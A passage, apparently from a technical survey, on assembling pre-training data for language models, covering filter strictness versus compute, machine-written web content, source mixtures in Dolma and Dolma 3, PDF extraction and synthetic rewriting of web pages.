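Weight decay pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, which discourages memorization. Doubling it recovered more than half of the performance lost by training for ten epochs, and Fang and colleagues suggest raising it in proportion to the square root of the number of epochs. With that change, ten epochs of the better text beat one epoch of the larger dataset at every compute budget they tried.

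DCLM-Baseline lost to the looser dataset when there were too few distinct tokens per parameter. Fang and colleagues expect that, when text is much scarcer than compute, repeating the looser text a couple of times would beat repeating DCLM-Baseline many times.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, had already seen such a reversal in models that match images with captions. Training on the roughly 10% of the data that their filter kept worked better at first, but training on the unfiltered data worked better once the model had seen each filtered example around 32 times. Strict filters can also fail for reasons other than scarcity. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that aggressive filtering made a GPT-like model worse on many tasks, and suspected that the filter's score was a poor measure of usefulness.

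### Training with no filter at all

Mohri and colleagues extended the question of looser filtering to the case where model size and training time are unlimited, and asked which dataset then gives the lowest loss. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM's pool and trained dense models (models that use all their parameters on every token) of 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They averaged the loss over three English datasets: C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a set of synthetic texts.

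For the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions. The last column follows from the shares they report.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| At least two very common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Limits on repetition within a page | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English-language check | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All RefinedWeb-style rules | 13% | 87 million |
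| Full DCLM-Baseline pipeline | 2.1% | 14 million |

For models with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text never did as well as the first four versions, even after 100 billion training tokens, about 150 epochs. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five versions after enough training, and it did so sooner in larger models. The lowest loss came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered text. As compute increased, unfiltered text went from the worst choice to the best.

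Unfiltered text still beat DCLM-Baseline when Mohri and colleagues increased the amount of DCLM-Baseline from 14 million to 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had. They repeated the comparison because 14 million tokens could have been far too few for a large model.

They then added two kinds of junk to the unfiltered sample: random strings drawn from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters, and extra web pages with their words in random order. Both hurt small models, but the harm shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, models trained with added shuffled pages did better than those trained on the clean sample alone after about 11 billion training tokens, except with the largest addition, eight times as much shuffled text as clean. Mohri and colleagues expect that mixture to win eventually too. A shuffled page about France still has "Paris" and "France" close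 together, so a large model can learn something from it. The shuffled pages did make models worse at predicting the first word of a document, since nothing before it shows whether the page is scrambled.

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can handle bad text with parameters that don't interfere with what it learns from good text. They illustrate this with a simple linear model that learns several unrelated tasks at once. Its capacity is its rank r, and the lowest average error it can reach is:

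error = σ²_(r+1) + … + σ²_ρ + noise

The σ values, ordered from largest to smallest, each measure the importance of one pattern in the data, and ρ is the number of patterns. If r is below ρ, the model has to leave out the least important patterns, so junk can displace a useful one. Once r reaches ρ, only noise remains, and the junk does no harm.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to plausible falsehoods. Enough pages claiming that the capital of France is Copenhagen would teach a model of any size the wrong answer. To see how common such pages are, Mohri and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge Common Crawl pages that matched rare keywords from four MMLU subjects. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one, though most pages did neither.

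### How far the no-filter result reaches

Repeating this experiment on all of Common Crawl would take too much compute, so Mohri and colleagues projected the result from smaller pools. They recorded how long a model has to train before unfiltered text beats the best result from the RefinedWeb version. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one epoch on a pool of 670 million tokens, three on 2 billion tokens and ten on 10 billion. The largest pool was 15 times the size of the smallest and needed about 150 times as many training tokens. With an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text won on the smallest pool but never on the largest. Larger pools need larger models as well as longer training, so the compute required for unfiltered text to win rises steeply.

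They fitted two curves, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other four epochs. On both curves, the crossing point for the 240-trillion-token pool is near 10^30 operations. That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 they cite for today's largest runs, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

The two curves agree on the compute but imply very different models. By the 6 × N × D rule, the first implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 epochs over all of Common Crawl, while the second implies about 170 trillion parameters. Their agreement on compute is therefore weaker support for the figure than it first appears.

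The projection also extends far beyond the experiment, from pools that span a factor of 15 to a full pool 24,000 times larger than the biggest of them. Some of the crossing points are extrapolations too, from runs that stopped before the curves met. The scaling study used only the RefinedWeb rules, so it gives no crossing point for DCLM-Baseline or for a dataset that repeats its best pages more often than the rest.

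Duplicates are a further problem. A random sample of 670 million tokens from a pool of 240 trillion contains few copies, but two thirds of Dolma 3's filtered documents were exact copies. In four epochs over the raw archive, a model could train on a widely copied page more than a hundred times. Mohri and colleagues don't expect duplicates to change their general conclusion, but they didn't test this.

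The experiments also covered only dense models, trained on text in random order and with equal weight. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters on each token, and such models may be more sensitive to bad data. Adding synthetic text would probably raise the crossing point, because it gives the filtered side more good tokens. No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared. The experiments support the conclusion that the best filter gets looser as compute grows relative to the supply of text, but the figure of 10^30 is much less certain.

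### Machine-written text in newer crawls

DCLM's pool ends in 2022, before much chatbot text had appeared on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured how much has appeared since. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, and ran detectors on every page with at least 500 characters of main text. They corrected the results for detector errors, estimating the error rates from labelled texts and from old snapshots, where almost any detection must be a false alarm.

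By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. It varied widely by type of page:

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
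| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Best-connected sites | 11.6% |
| Least-connected sites | 27.5% |

These figures don't measure quality. They also combine pages that a model wrote from scratch with pages that a person wrote and a model polished, and the corrections can't remove all the uncertainty in the detectors. Still, a builder who adds recent snapshots to get more English text also adds a good deal of text written by earlier models. Mohri and colleagues say it is unclear whether this will do harm.

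Some of the new junk is deliberate. Website owners can use tools such as Nepenthes to trap crawlers in a maze of automatically generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports one such page in FineWeb, which describes something that "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". FineWeb's language filter had scored the page 0.985 for English. The study's reproduction of the FineWeb pipeline removed 97.0% of archived maze pages. This nonsense resembles the shuffled pages that large models tolerated. Fluent pages with invented facts are a greater worry, because they look like good writing to a classifier and can teach a model something false.

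### Choosing a filter for a compute budget

Strict filtering is still better for builders with little compute. Unfiltered text was the worst choice at the low end of the compute range Mohri and colleagues studied, and they expect filtering to stay important wherever compute is the bottleneck, as it is for most open projects. Pre-training the larger Olmo 3 took about 10^24 operations, a million times fewer than the projected crossing point. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, which DCLM-Baseline can supply without repeating a page.

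Larger budgets call for something in between, and Beam provides independent evidence of this shift. Reflection AI sorted its English web text into 20 quality tiers of equal size and tested how many to keep. Keeping the top three tiers worked best for the smallest test models, and keeping the top six worked best for the largest. The full run was much bigger than these tests, so the team kept nine tiers, or 45% of the text. They repeated the best pages about twice and the average page 1.5 times. Sampling all nine tiers equally would have taken roughly 10% more compute to reach the same loss. All this text had already passed heuristic rules, so the result supports looser classifiers but doesn't show that builders can do without filters.

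The tests could detect this shift because Reflection AI had shrunk the supply of text along with the models. DCLM's contest would hide it, because its pools are so large that a small model never has to repeat text, even after strict filtering. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies this as a general flaw in small experiments on data mixtures. A scarce source that a small model reads once may be repeated many times in the full run. Keeping the number of repeats the same at both scales made the small tests better predictors.

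Builders can also recover good text that standard rules delete by mistake, whatever their budget. Reflection AI separated mathematics, code and science pages from the rest before filtering and wrote different rules for each. The MassiveText rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in the technical pages the team kept. That is about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of all the distinct text in Beam's training mix.

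## Combining web text with papers, code and other sources

Besides ordinary web pages, builders can get good text from research papers, program code, books and encyclopedias, which have long been part of the training text for large models. There is much less of this material than web text, so builders have to decide what share each source should have and how often to repeat it.

### The original Dolma

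Soldaini and colleagues built the first Dolma from six sources.

| Source | Type of text | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages | 2,479 | 81.0% |
| GitHub | Program code | 411 | 13.4% |
| Reddit | Social media posts | 89 | 2.9% |
| Semantic Scholar | Academic papers | 70 | 2.3% |
| Project Gutenberg | Public-domain books | 6.0 | 0.2% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Encyclopedias and textbooks | 4.3 | 0.1% |

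They chose these sources mainly because other developers were known to use similar ones. They wanted researchers to be able to study a corpus like those used to train the leading models, and they included only English text for the same reason.

They also expected varied sources to produce a model that handles more kinds of text. To check, they trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens from each of six corpora and measured how well each model predicted text from Paloma, a collection of hundreds of different text sources. The models trained on Dolma, RedPajama v1 and The Pile, which all mix sources, did better than those trained on C4, RefinedWeb and a third corpus, which all contain only web pages. Paloma gives small domains as much weight as large ones, so a good result reflects breadth and is weak evidence of how well a model performs tasks.

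Each source needed its own cleaning. The code came from the Stack, a collection of permissively licensed GitHub projects. Soldaini and colleagues dropped data files, projects with few or no stars from GitHub users, files with too few or too many code comments, and files that contained passwords or other secrets. For Reddit, they compared three ways of turning a discussion into documents: keeping every post and comment separate, joining comments into dialogues, and joining the whole thread. Keeping posts and comments separate gave the best models, perhaps because the formatting needed to join them was artificial.

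They also tested how much code to include, using mixtures of C4 and code.

| Test | No code | 5% code | 15% code |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (simple reasoning puzzles) | 0.0 | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| WebNLG (turning data into sentences) | 16.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), solved by writing Python | 11.8 | 14.2 | 14.7 |

Code helped on all three tests, including the two that involve no programming. On bAbI and GSM8K, most of the gain came from the first 5% of code, and the difference between 5% and 15% was within the variation between random seeds. When the models answered GSM8K questions directly instead of writing Python, they got none right.

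A model trained on web text alone predicted academic papers and code poorly. A small share of papers in the training data was enough for good predictions of academic text, and models trained on mixtures with 4.9% and 24.2% papers predicted it almost equally well.

### When curated sources help

DCLM tested whether mixing other sources into web text raises benchmark scores. At the 1B-1x scale, it replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, papers, GitHub code, and Stack Exchange questions and answers, in the proportions Meta used for the first LLaMA.

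| Web text | CORE, web only | CORE, with curated sources | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 |
| RedPajama's web text | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 | −1.2 |

With a fixed number of training tokens, every token from Wikipedia or GitHub replaces a web token. This helps if the web text is mediocre, but it helps less as the web filter improves. DCLM-Baseline's classifier had already selected pages that were more useful for these tests than the curated mixture.

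The experiment tried only one proportion, though, and a third is a large share. Dolma's results suggest that a model can learn much of what papers and code offer from a share of about 5%. DCLM's tests also focus on language understanding, so they would not measure most of the benefit of code. For its largest model, DCLM added code and mathematics to DCLM-Baseline to make the model more broadly useful.

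### The sources in Dolma 3

For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues collected a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens and drew a training mix of 5.93 trillion from it. The last column shows the average number of times the mix uses each token in the pool, which is the mix's token count divided by the pool's.

| Source | Pool (billions of tokens) | Mix (billions of tokens) | Share of mix | Average uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
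| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Science PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Stack-Edu (code) | 137 | 409 | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| FineMath (mathematical web pages) | 34.1 | 152 | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv (papers in LaTeX) | 21.4 | 50.8 | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.04% | 0.7 |

Stack-Edu is GitHub code filtered for its value in teaching programming. It is much smaller than Dolma's code collection, so Dolma 3 uses each file about three times to get almost as many code tokens as Dolma. FineMath consists of Common Crawl pages that teach mathematics, extracted again to preserve the formulas. Ettinger and colleagues kept the pages that a classifier rated at least 3 out of 4. They also included papers from the preprint server arXiv because these keep their original LaTeX, the code in which mathematicians write formulas.

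The list no longer includes Reddit or Project Gutenberg. Ettinger and colleagues generally use a source for pre-training only if it is large enough to affect a run of several trillion tokens, and save small, valuable sources for a short second stage that they call midtraining. Wikipedia is a tiny exception to this rule.

A small source can make up a large share of that second stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on Ai2's previous generation of models, gives the mixture for the final 50 billion training tokens of the 7-billion-parameter model. Wikipedia and Wikibooks were 7.1% of it, mathematics 20.8%, and web pages a little under half. Most of the midtraining data for Olmo 3 is text that models wrote, which the next section covers.

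### Predicting the best mix from small models

Early dataset builders chose the proportions of their sources by hand. For Gopher, DeepMind's researchers fixed the shares of Wikipedia and GitHub, which together made up 5%, and tried seven ways of dividing the other 95% among two web corpora, books and news. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that they settled on 60% web pages, 30% books and 10% news for that 95%.

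Seven mixtures cover few of the possible combinations when there are dozens of sources and topics, so later methods use small models to search for good proportions. *GEM* (2026) describes two of these methods. DoReMi trains a small reference model, then trains a second small model while raising the share of whatever text the second model predicts worst compared with the reference. RegMix trains many small models on different mixtures and fits a formula that predicts the results of other mixtures. Such methods are hard to compare fairly. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) notes that the tokenizer, model configuration and order of the text probably all affect the results, so the study recomputed several methods' mixtures for Dolma with one common setup.

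Ettinger and colleagues followed the RegMix approach. They used a fastText classifier to divide the web text into 24 topics, such as "Politics" and "Food and Dining". Then they sorted each topic by the score of a quality classifier and cut it into 20 equal tiers, which made 480 groups. On 20,000 test pages, about 76% of the topic labels were correct, and only 61% of the pages labeled "Software Development" belonged there. Raising a topic's share therefore also brings in many pages about other topics.

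The regression sets only the shares of the 24 topics, and a separate method, described below, handles the quality tiers. The search for topic shares has three steps.

Each small model has 30 million parameters and trains on 3 billion tokens, five times what the 20-to-1 rule recommends. The topic shares are drawn at random for each model, but on average they match the natural distribution, meaning each topic's share of the available text. Ettinger and colleagues train about five models per topic, or about 120 for 24 topics. By the 6 × N × D rule, training all 120 takes about a ninth of the computation needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

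**Fitting a formula to each test.** The score is in bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is according to the model, divided by the answer's length. Lower is better. For each test, the formula is:

score = c + e^(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a₂₄p₂₄)

The p values are the topics' shares, and c and the a values are fitted by regression. Lower scores are better, so a topic with a strongly negative a helps on that test. Suppose there are only two kinds of text, c is 0.4, and a is −2 for code and −0.5 for everything else. The predicted score is 0.92 with 10% code, 0.79 with 30%, and 0.69 with 50%, so each increase helps a little less than the one before.

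**Finding the best shares.** A search looks for the mixture with the lowest average predicted score, subject to a limit on repetition. If source j has N tokens, the run needs R tokens and no text may repeat more than k times, the source's share can be at most:

p_j ≤ k × N_j / R

If a training run of 6 trillion tokens draws on 137 billion tokens of code and uses each no more than four times, code can make up at most 9.1% of the mixture. Ettinger and colleagues avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times. FineMath's average of 4.5 uses is within that range, so its limited supply probably held down its share.

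The chosen mixture gave much more weight to science, mathematics, technology and software development. In models with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, it improved the score over the natural distribution by 0.056 bits per byte on average and by as much as 0.209 on one test. Scores worsened on 13 of the 54 tests, by at most 0.035. Among programming languages, the method favoured Python over Java and Markdown, and this brought modest gains on all but two coding tests.

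The result depends on which tests are used. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the search three times, each time minimizing the score on only one kind of test.

| Mixture | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Chosen for question answering | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Chosen for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Chosen for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
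| Dolma 3's mixture | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

Ettinger and colleagues attribute the specialized mixtures' lead to the trade-offs a general mixture has to make. That can't be the whole explanation, because the mixture chosen for mathematics beats Dolma 3's on both mathematics and question answering and is only 0.008 behind on code. The search improved a great deal on the natural distribution, but better mixtures evidently existed.

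### Adding sources without starting again

A corpus keeps changing while a team builds it. The PDFs for Dolma 3, for example, were ready much later than the other sources, and training a new set of small models after every change would take a lot of compute. Ettinger and colleagues therefore used a method they call conditional mixing. They kept the existing mix fixed, treated it as a single source, and searched only for the proportions in which to combine it with the new sources.

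Suppose the existing mixture is 80% web text and 20% code. If experiments with the small models show that PDFs should make up 15% of the new mixture, web text and code split the remaining 85% in their old proportions, which gives 68% web text, 17% code and 15% PDFs.

They did this in three rounds. The first round set the shares of web topics and main sources, the second set the shares of programming languages within the code, and the third set the shares of topics within the PDFs. Their own web text was not ready for the first round, so they used DCLM-Baseline and expected the preferred shares to carry over. This is plausible, but DCLM-Baseline had already been through a strict filter, so the value of a given topic could differ between the two datasets.

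Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, examined the whole method afterwards. They found that:

- Models with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixtures much as 1-billion-parameter models did, with a correlation of about 0.89 or higher. For models with 1 million parameters, it was only 0.73.
- The number of small models needed grows in proportion to the number of sources or topics, m. About 3 × (m + 1) are enough, or 75 for 24 topics, whereas some earlier work had assumed that the number grows with the square of m.
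- Taking the mixture with the best predicted score is a mistake, because the predictions are imperfect. Mixtures pulled somewhat towards the natural distribution produced better models.

They also simulated a project in which the data changes five times, growing from 24 web topics to 64 sources and topics, and trained 1-billion-parameter models on the final mixtures.

| Method | Small models trained | Gain over natural distribution |
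|---|---|---|
| Search again from scratch after every change | 832 | 12.2% |
| Freeze all unchanged proportions | 216 | 11.6% |
| Freeze most, but search again where sources overlap | 272 | 12.0% |

Searching from scratch gained only 10.8% when limited to a similar number of small models. The best frozen mixture reached the natural distribution's final score in a third as many training steps. Freezing works less well when old and new sources help with the same skills. After adding GitHub code, for example, a builder should also reconsider the share of web pages about software.

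These gains would probably be smaller in a large training run. Chen and colleagues set their repetition limits for a run of 1 trillion tokens, where the 137 billion tokens of code could fill up to 55% of the mixture. In a run of 6 trillion tokens, the limit falls to 9%, so the mixture has to stay closer to the natural distribution. They also checked the small models only against models with 1 billion parameters, while the larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion.

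### Repeating the best pages

Once the topic shares are fixed, the builders still have to choose pages within each topic. A flat filter, like DCLM's, keeps everything above a cut-off and treats it all alike. Ettinger and colleagues instead gave each quality tier its own number of copies, a method they call quality-aware upsampling. The copies follow a curve:

f(x) = C × (x − 0.4)^p × e^(λ(x − 0.4))

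Here x is a page's position in the quality ranking of its topic, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and f(x) is the average number of times the mix uses pages at that position. The formula applies above x = 0.4, and the mix leaves out the worst 40% of pages. For each topic, a search finds values of C, p and λ such that the average of f over all pages gives the number of tokens the topic needs and no tier appears more than seven times.

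For example, if a topic has 100 billion tokens and the mix needs 60 billion of them, C is 3.33 when p is 1 and λ is 0. Pages in the best tier appear 1.9 times on average, and those in the tier from 70% to 75% appear about 1.1 times. Pages just above the cut-off appear 0.08 times on average, so the program picks about one in twelve of them. If the mix needed 200 billion tokens from the same topic, the best pages would appear 6.4 times, close to the limit.

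Ettinger and colleagues compared the curves with four flat filters, using 1-billion-parameter models and repeating data as much as each filter would require in the full run. The flat filters kept between the top 50% and the top 5% of pages. Their best scores were 1.031 on question answering, 0.843 on mathematics and 0.880 on code, compared with 1.000, 0.740 and 0.719 for the curves. No single flat filter was best on all three.

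A second experiment combined the curves with the topic shares.

| Method | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic shares only | 1.005 | 0.778 | 0.872 |
| Quality curves only | 1.022 | 0.821 | 0.809 |
| Both, as in Dolma 3 | 0.993 | 0.758 | 0.783 |

Using topic shares and quality curves together gave the best results on every kind of test. Topic shares helped more with mathematics and question answering, and quality curves helped more with code. But the curves alone did much worse here than in the first experiment, where they led the flat filters by a wide margin. The first experiment may have overstated their advantage, because it limited the flat filters to the supply of text they would have in the full run but set the target for the curves directly at 100 billion tokens. This may have let the curves draw on more distinct good pages. Their advantage over flat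 filtering is therefore probably real but smaller than the first experiment suggests.

### PDFs as a new supply

Most corpora built from Common Crawl use only its HTML pages. Reports, manuals and academic papers are often PDFs, which are hard to read automatically. A PDF is a list of drawing commands that place each letter on the page, with no reliable record of paragraphs, columns or reading order. A scanned document may contain only pictures of its pages.

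For Dolma 3, Ai2 ran its own crawler, which obeys robots.txt and starts from academic sites and paper repositories. It collected 238 million unique PDFs dating up to December 2024.

| Stage | Documents left (millions) |
|---|---|
| Start | 238 |
| Text extracted, non-English documents and spam removed | 160 |
| Near-copies removed | 156 |
| Documents with personal data removed | 148 |
| Further rules applied | 108 |

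Ettinger and colleagues extracted the text with olmOCR, an Ai2 model that transcribes images of pages. If it failed on a page, they used an ordinary PDF reader instead, and they dropped any document that needed this for more than one page in 250.

The personal-data filter described earlier used two models from Google's Gemma series. One read only the first page of each document and the other only the first 5,000 characters, so the filter would miss personal details later in a long document.

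The final rules removed 40 million documents, far more than the steps for duplicates and personal data combined. They dropped documents that were more than 30% tables or 20% numbers, along with non-English text that the earlier check had missed.

The released pool contains 101 million PDFs totaling 972 billion tokens. They average about 9,600 tokens each, compared with about 840 for a web page in the same dataset. About 22 million of the PDFs are longer than 8,000 tokens. Ettinger and colleagues also used long PDFs to train Olmo 3 to work with longer texts.

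*FinePDFs* (Hugging Face, 2025) describes a corpus of more than 3 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages, built from PDFs in Common Crawl. PDFs make up only about 0.6% of the crawl, and the crawler's old size limit cut many of them short. In one 2023 snapshot, about a quarter of the PDFs were truncated, compared with 2% of the HTML pages. Hugging Face tried to download 303 million truncated PDFs again and recovered 137 million usable ones. The success rate was far lower for older snapshots because so many links had died. After combining the recovered PDFs with the complete ones and removing exact copies and damaged files, Hugging Face had 1.29 billion PDFs.

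Reading every page as an image would have cost too much. The model Hugging Face chose can read about five pages a second on one H100. If the average file had ten pages, the whole collection would take about 700,000 GPU-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. Hugging Face trained a small classifier to find the documents that needed to be read as images, mostly scans, and processed the rest with Docling, a program that works out the page layout and then uses the text already in the file. The team chose Docling by training small models on the output of seven extraction programs and comparing the models' scores.

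Text extraction methods make different mistakes. Docling can put text in the wrong order or split words. A model that reads images handles layout better but sometimes invents names, tables or whole pages, and Hugging Face warns that these errors are hard to detect. Ai2 used such a model for nearly all the documents in its corpus, so the corpus may contain the same errors.

Removing every table from FinePDFs gave the best benchmark scores, but Hugging Face suspected that this was partly because only two of the tasks required reading a table. The team repaired the broken tables and kept the rest.

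FinePDFs is almost as large as DCLM-Baseline, but it spans many languages and its text varies in usefulness. Its educational subset, Hugging Face's *FinePDFs-Edu*, has about 350 billion tokens in 69 languages. PDFs add substantially to the supply of good text, though much less than the web does. This is largely a one-time gain, because builders have already collected most of the PDFs that Common Crawl had accumulated.

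## Rewritten and generated text

Builders who run short of good pages can have a language model write more text. The model can write new documents on chosen topics. Cosmopedia, a Hugging Face collection of about 27 billion tokens, consists of textbooks, blog posts and stories that Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from Mistral, wrote this way. A model can also rephrase an existing page, turn it into questions and answers, or translate it.

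*BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data-curation company DatologyAI, argues that writing text from scratch needs a large, expensive model and copies that model's gaps and mistakes, while a small model can rephrase a page because the page supplies the facts. DatologyAI compared the two approaches by training 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, half of them good web text. The average score on 14 tests was 47.1% when the other half was Cosmopedia, which was written from scratch, 46.7% when it was plain summaries of the same web text by an 8-billion-parameter model, and 45.5% when it was the web text repeated. Summarizing therefore gave most of the benefit at much lower cost.

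### One page through a rewriting prompt

*Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewrote pages that had passed the heuristic filters. DCLM's classifier would have discarded most of these pages. One was an article about surgery without blood transfusions. Someone had apparently run it through software that replaces words with near-synonyms, which produced phrases such as "get hold of your neighborhood healthcare method". Several of its sentences are also interrupted by Serbian search phrases about the price of heart monitoring in Belgrade.

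The prompt presents the page to Llama 3.3 70B as an AI assistant's draft. It instructs the model to work out the draft's purpose, plan as an expert would, and then write a better version that keeps the useful details, drops the noise and is at least as long. The model puts its planning and the finished text between different markers so they are easy to separate.

The new version has about 330 words, compared with 160 in the original. The Serbian phrases are gone, the grammar is correct, and the main points are still there, including the warning that emergency operations may still need transfusions. But the model added that avoiding transfusions lowers the risk of complications, which was not on the original page, and a conclusion that mostly repeats the rest.

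Another page was nonsense built around search phrases such as "insert excel into onenote". Llama turned it into a step-by-step guide with three methods. The page contained no instructions, so every step, and any mistakes in them, came from the model.

### Does rewriting beat repetition?

Nguyen and colleagues rewrote their whole pool of web pages, scored the results with a fastText classifier like DCLM's, and kept the top 10%. About 82% of the rewritten pages they kept had originals that would not have made DCLM's top 10%. They then trained models at three of DCLM's scales. There was so little filtered web text that training took four passes over it. Adding an equal amount of rewritten text halved the number of passes, as did filtering a pool of web pages twice as large.

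| Scale | Filtered web text (CORE) | With rewritten text | Filtered from twice the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B-1x | 28.9 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| 3B-1x | 36.2 | 36.4 | 36.9 |
| 7B-1x | 42.0 | 44.5 | 42.5 |

Rewriting helped about as much as doubling the supply of web pages, and more than that for the largest model, whose MMLU score rose from 32.6 to 44.7. The 1.3-point gain that Nguyen and colleagues report at the middle scale depended on changing the mixture to 60% web text and 40% rewritten text. Rewritten text alone did worse than filtered web text at both scales where they tried it.

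They used this method to generate about 400 billion tokens, at 88,000 H100 hours per 100 billion, or roughly $700,000 in total at $2 an hour. Generating them all took about 95 times the compute needed to train one model at the 7B-1x scale. They argue that builders can spread the cost over many models, which is reasonable for an open dataset.

### Nemotron-CC

In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) applied rewriting on a larger scale for Nvidia. Their corpus draws on 99 Common Crawl snapshots and has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 4.4 trillion are original web text and 1.9 trillion are generated.

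Nemotron-CC ranked every page with three quality classifiers, kept the highest of each page's three ranks, and sorted the pages into five quality levels. It rewrote only the top and bottom levels, using Mistral NeMo 12B. It rewrote the worst pages to remove errors and clutter, and the best pages to produce several versions of the same content, so that a model could learn from it repeatedly without reading the same words.

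| Source | Form of the new text | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level (403 billion tokens) | Wikipedia-style rewrite | 336.3 |
| Highest level (451 billion tokens) | Wikipedia-style rewrite | 372.9 |
| | Questions and answers | 499.5 |
| | Textbook-style passages of useful knowledge | 303.6 |
| | Lists of facts | 203.2 |
| | Condensed version | 157.6 |

Mistral NeMo tended to leave out detail when given long passages, so pages were cut into segments of at most 512 to 2,000 tokens, depending on the task. The questions and answers were added to the end of the segment they came from. The 499.5 billion tokens probably include those segments, since the total is only slightly larger than the original text. If so, the corpus contains well under 1.9 trillion machine-written tokens.

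Su and colleagues tested Nemotron-CC by training 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, 73% of them from the dataset being tested. The model trained on the full corpus scored 53.0 on MMLU, about the same as the one trained on DCLM-Baseline (53.4). The model trained on the corpus's best 1.1 trillion tokens scored 59.0. The researchers also trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, just under half from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on the same number of tokens. Averaged over ten tests, its lead was only half a point.

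These comparisons mix the effect of rewriting with that of choosing better pages. Another experiment separates them:

| Training text | Average of ten tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Web text including the worst pages | 52.5 | 48.2 |
| The same, with the worst pages rewritten | 54.0 | 47.1 |
| Mixture with the best pages repeated eight times | 55.8 | 53.4 |
| The same, with four of the eight repeats replaced by generated text | 56.7 | 53.6 |

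Rewriting added 0.9 to 1.5 points on average but barely changed the MMLU score. Most of the 5.6-point lead over DCLM-Baseline on MMLU therefore probably came from the choice of pages.

### Which rewrites work best

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the prompts from several earlier projects under one set-up in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens. Half of the tokens came from FineWeb pages that scored 4 or 5 for educational value, and half came from rewrites of such pages by the small model Gemma 3 1B. They averaged the results over 12 tests.

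| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| The FineWeb pages alone | 11.8 |
| DCLM-Baseline alone | 13.8 |
| With textbook-style passages (Nemotron-CC's prompt) | 11.8 |
| With Wikipedia-style rewrites (Nemotron-CC's prompt) | 13.1 |
| With guided rewrites (Nguyen and colleagues' prompt) | 13.7 |
| With questions and answers (Nemotron-CC's prompt) | 14.6 |
| With tables, each followed by a question | 14.8 |
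| With mathematical word problems | 15.3 |

Nearly every prompt beat the FineWeb pages alone, which are the fairer baseline because the rewrites came from pages like them. Niklaus and colleagues, however, conclude that most of the older prompts add little, because only the questions and answers clearly beat DCLM-Baseline.

A larger rewriter did not help much. Word problems written by the 27-billion-parameter Gemma gave a score of 14.8, slightly below the 1-billion-parameter version's 15.3. The exception was the prompt from *Recycling the Web*, which requires several steps of planning and worked better with a 4-billion-parameter model. Niklaus and colleagues used the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion generated tokens. Building it took about 14,700 H100 hours, or $29,000 at $2 an hour.

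The choice of pages to rewrite also matters. In a test for *BeyondWeb*, adding rewritten poor pages to good web text gave 48.6%, compared with 45.6% for adding the poor pages without rewriting them. Adding rewritten good pages gave 49.2%, even though the model was already training on the originals. Niklaus and colleagues also found that good pages made better source text for rewriting. Rewriting rejected pages is therefore useful, but a builder should probably rewrite the best pages first.

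An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.7% with DatologyAI's method, which combines several kinds of rewriting, 61.1% with Nemotron-CC's generated text, and 56.6% with RedPajama web text alone. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, started from a carefully selected part of DCLM, and some of its lead may come from that selection.

### Translation

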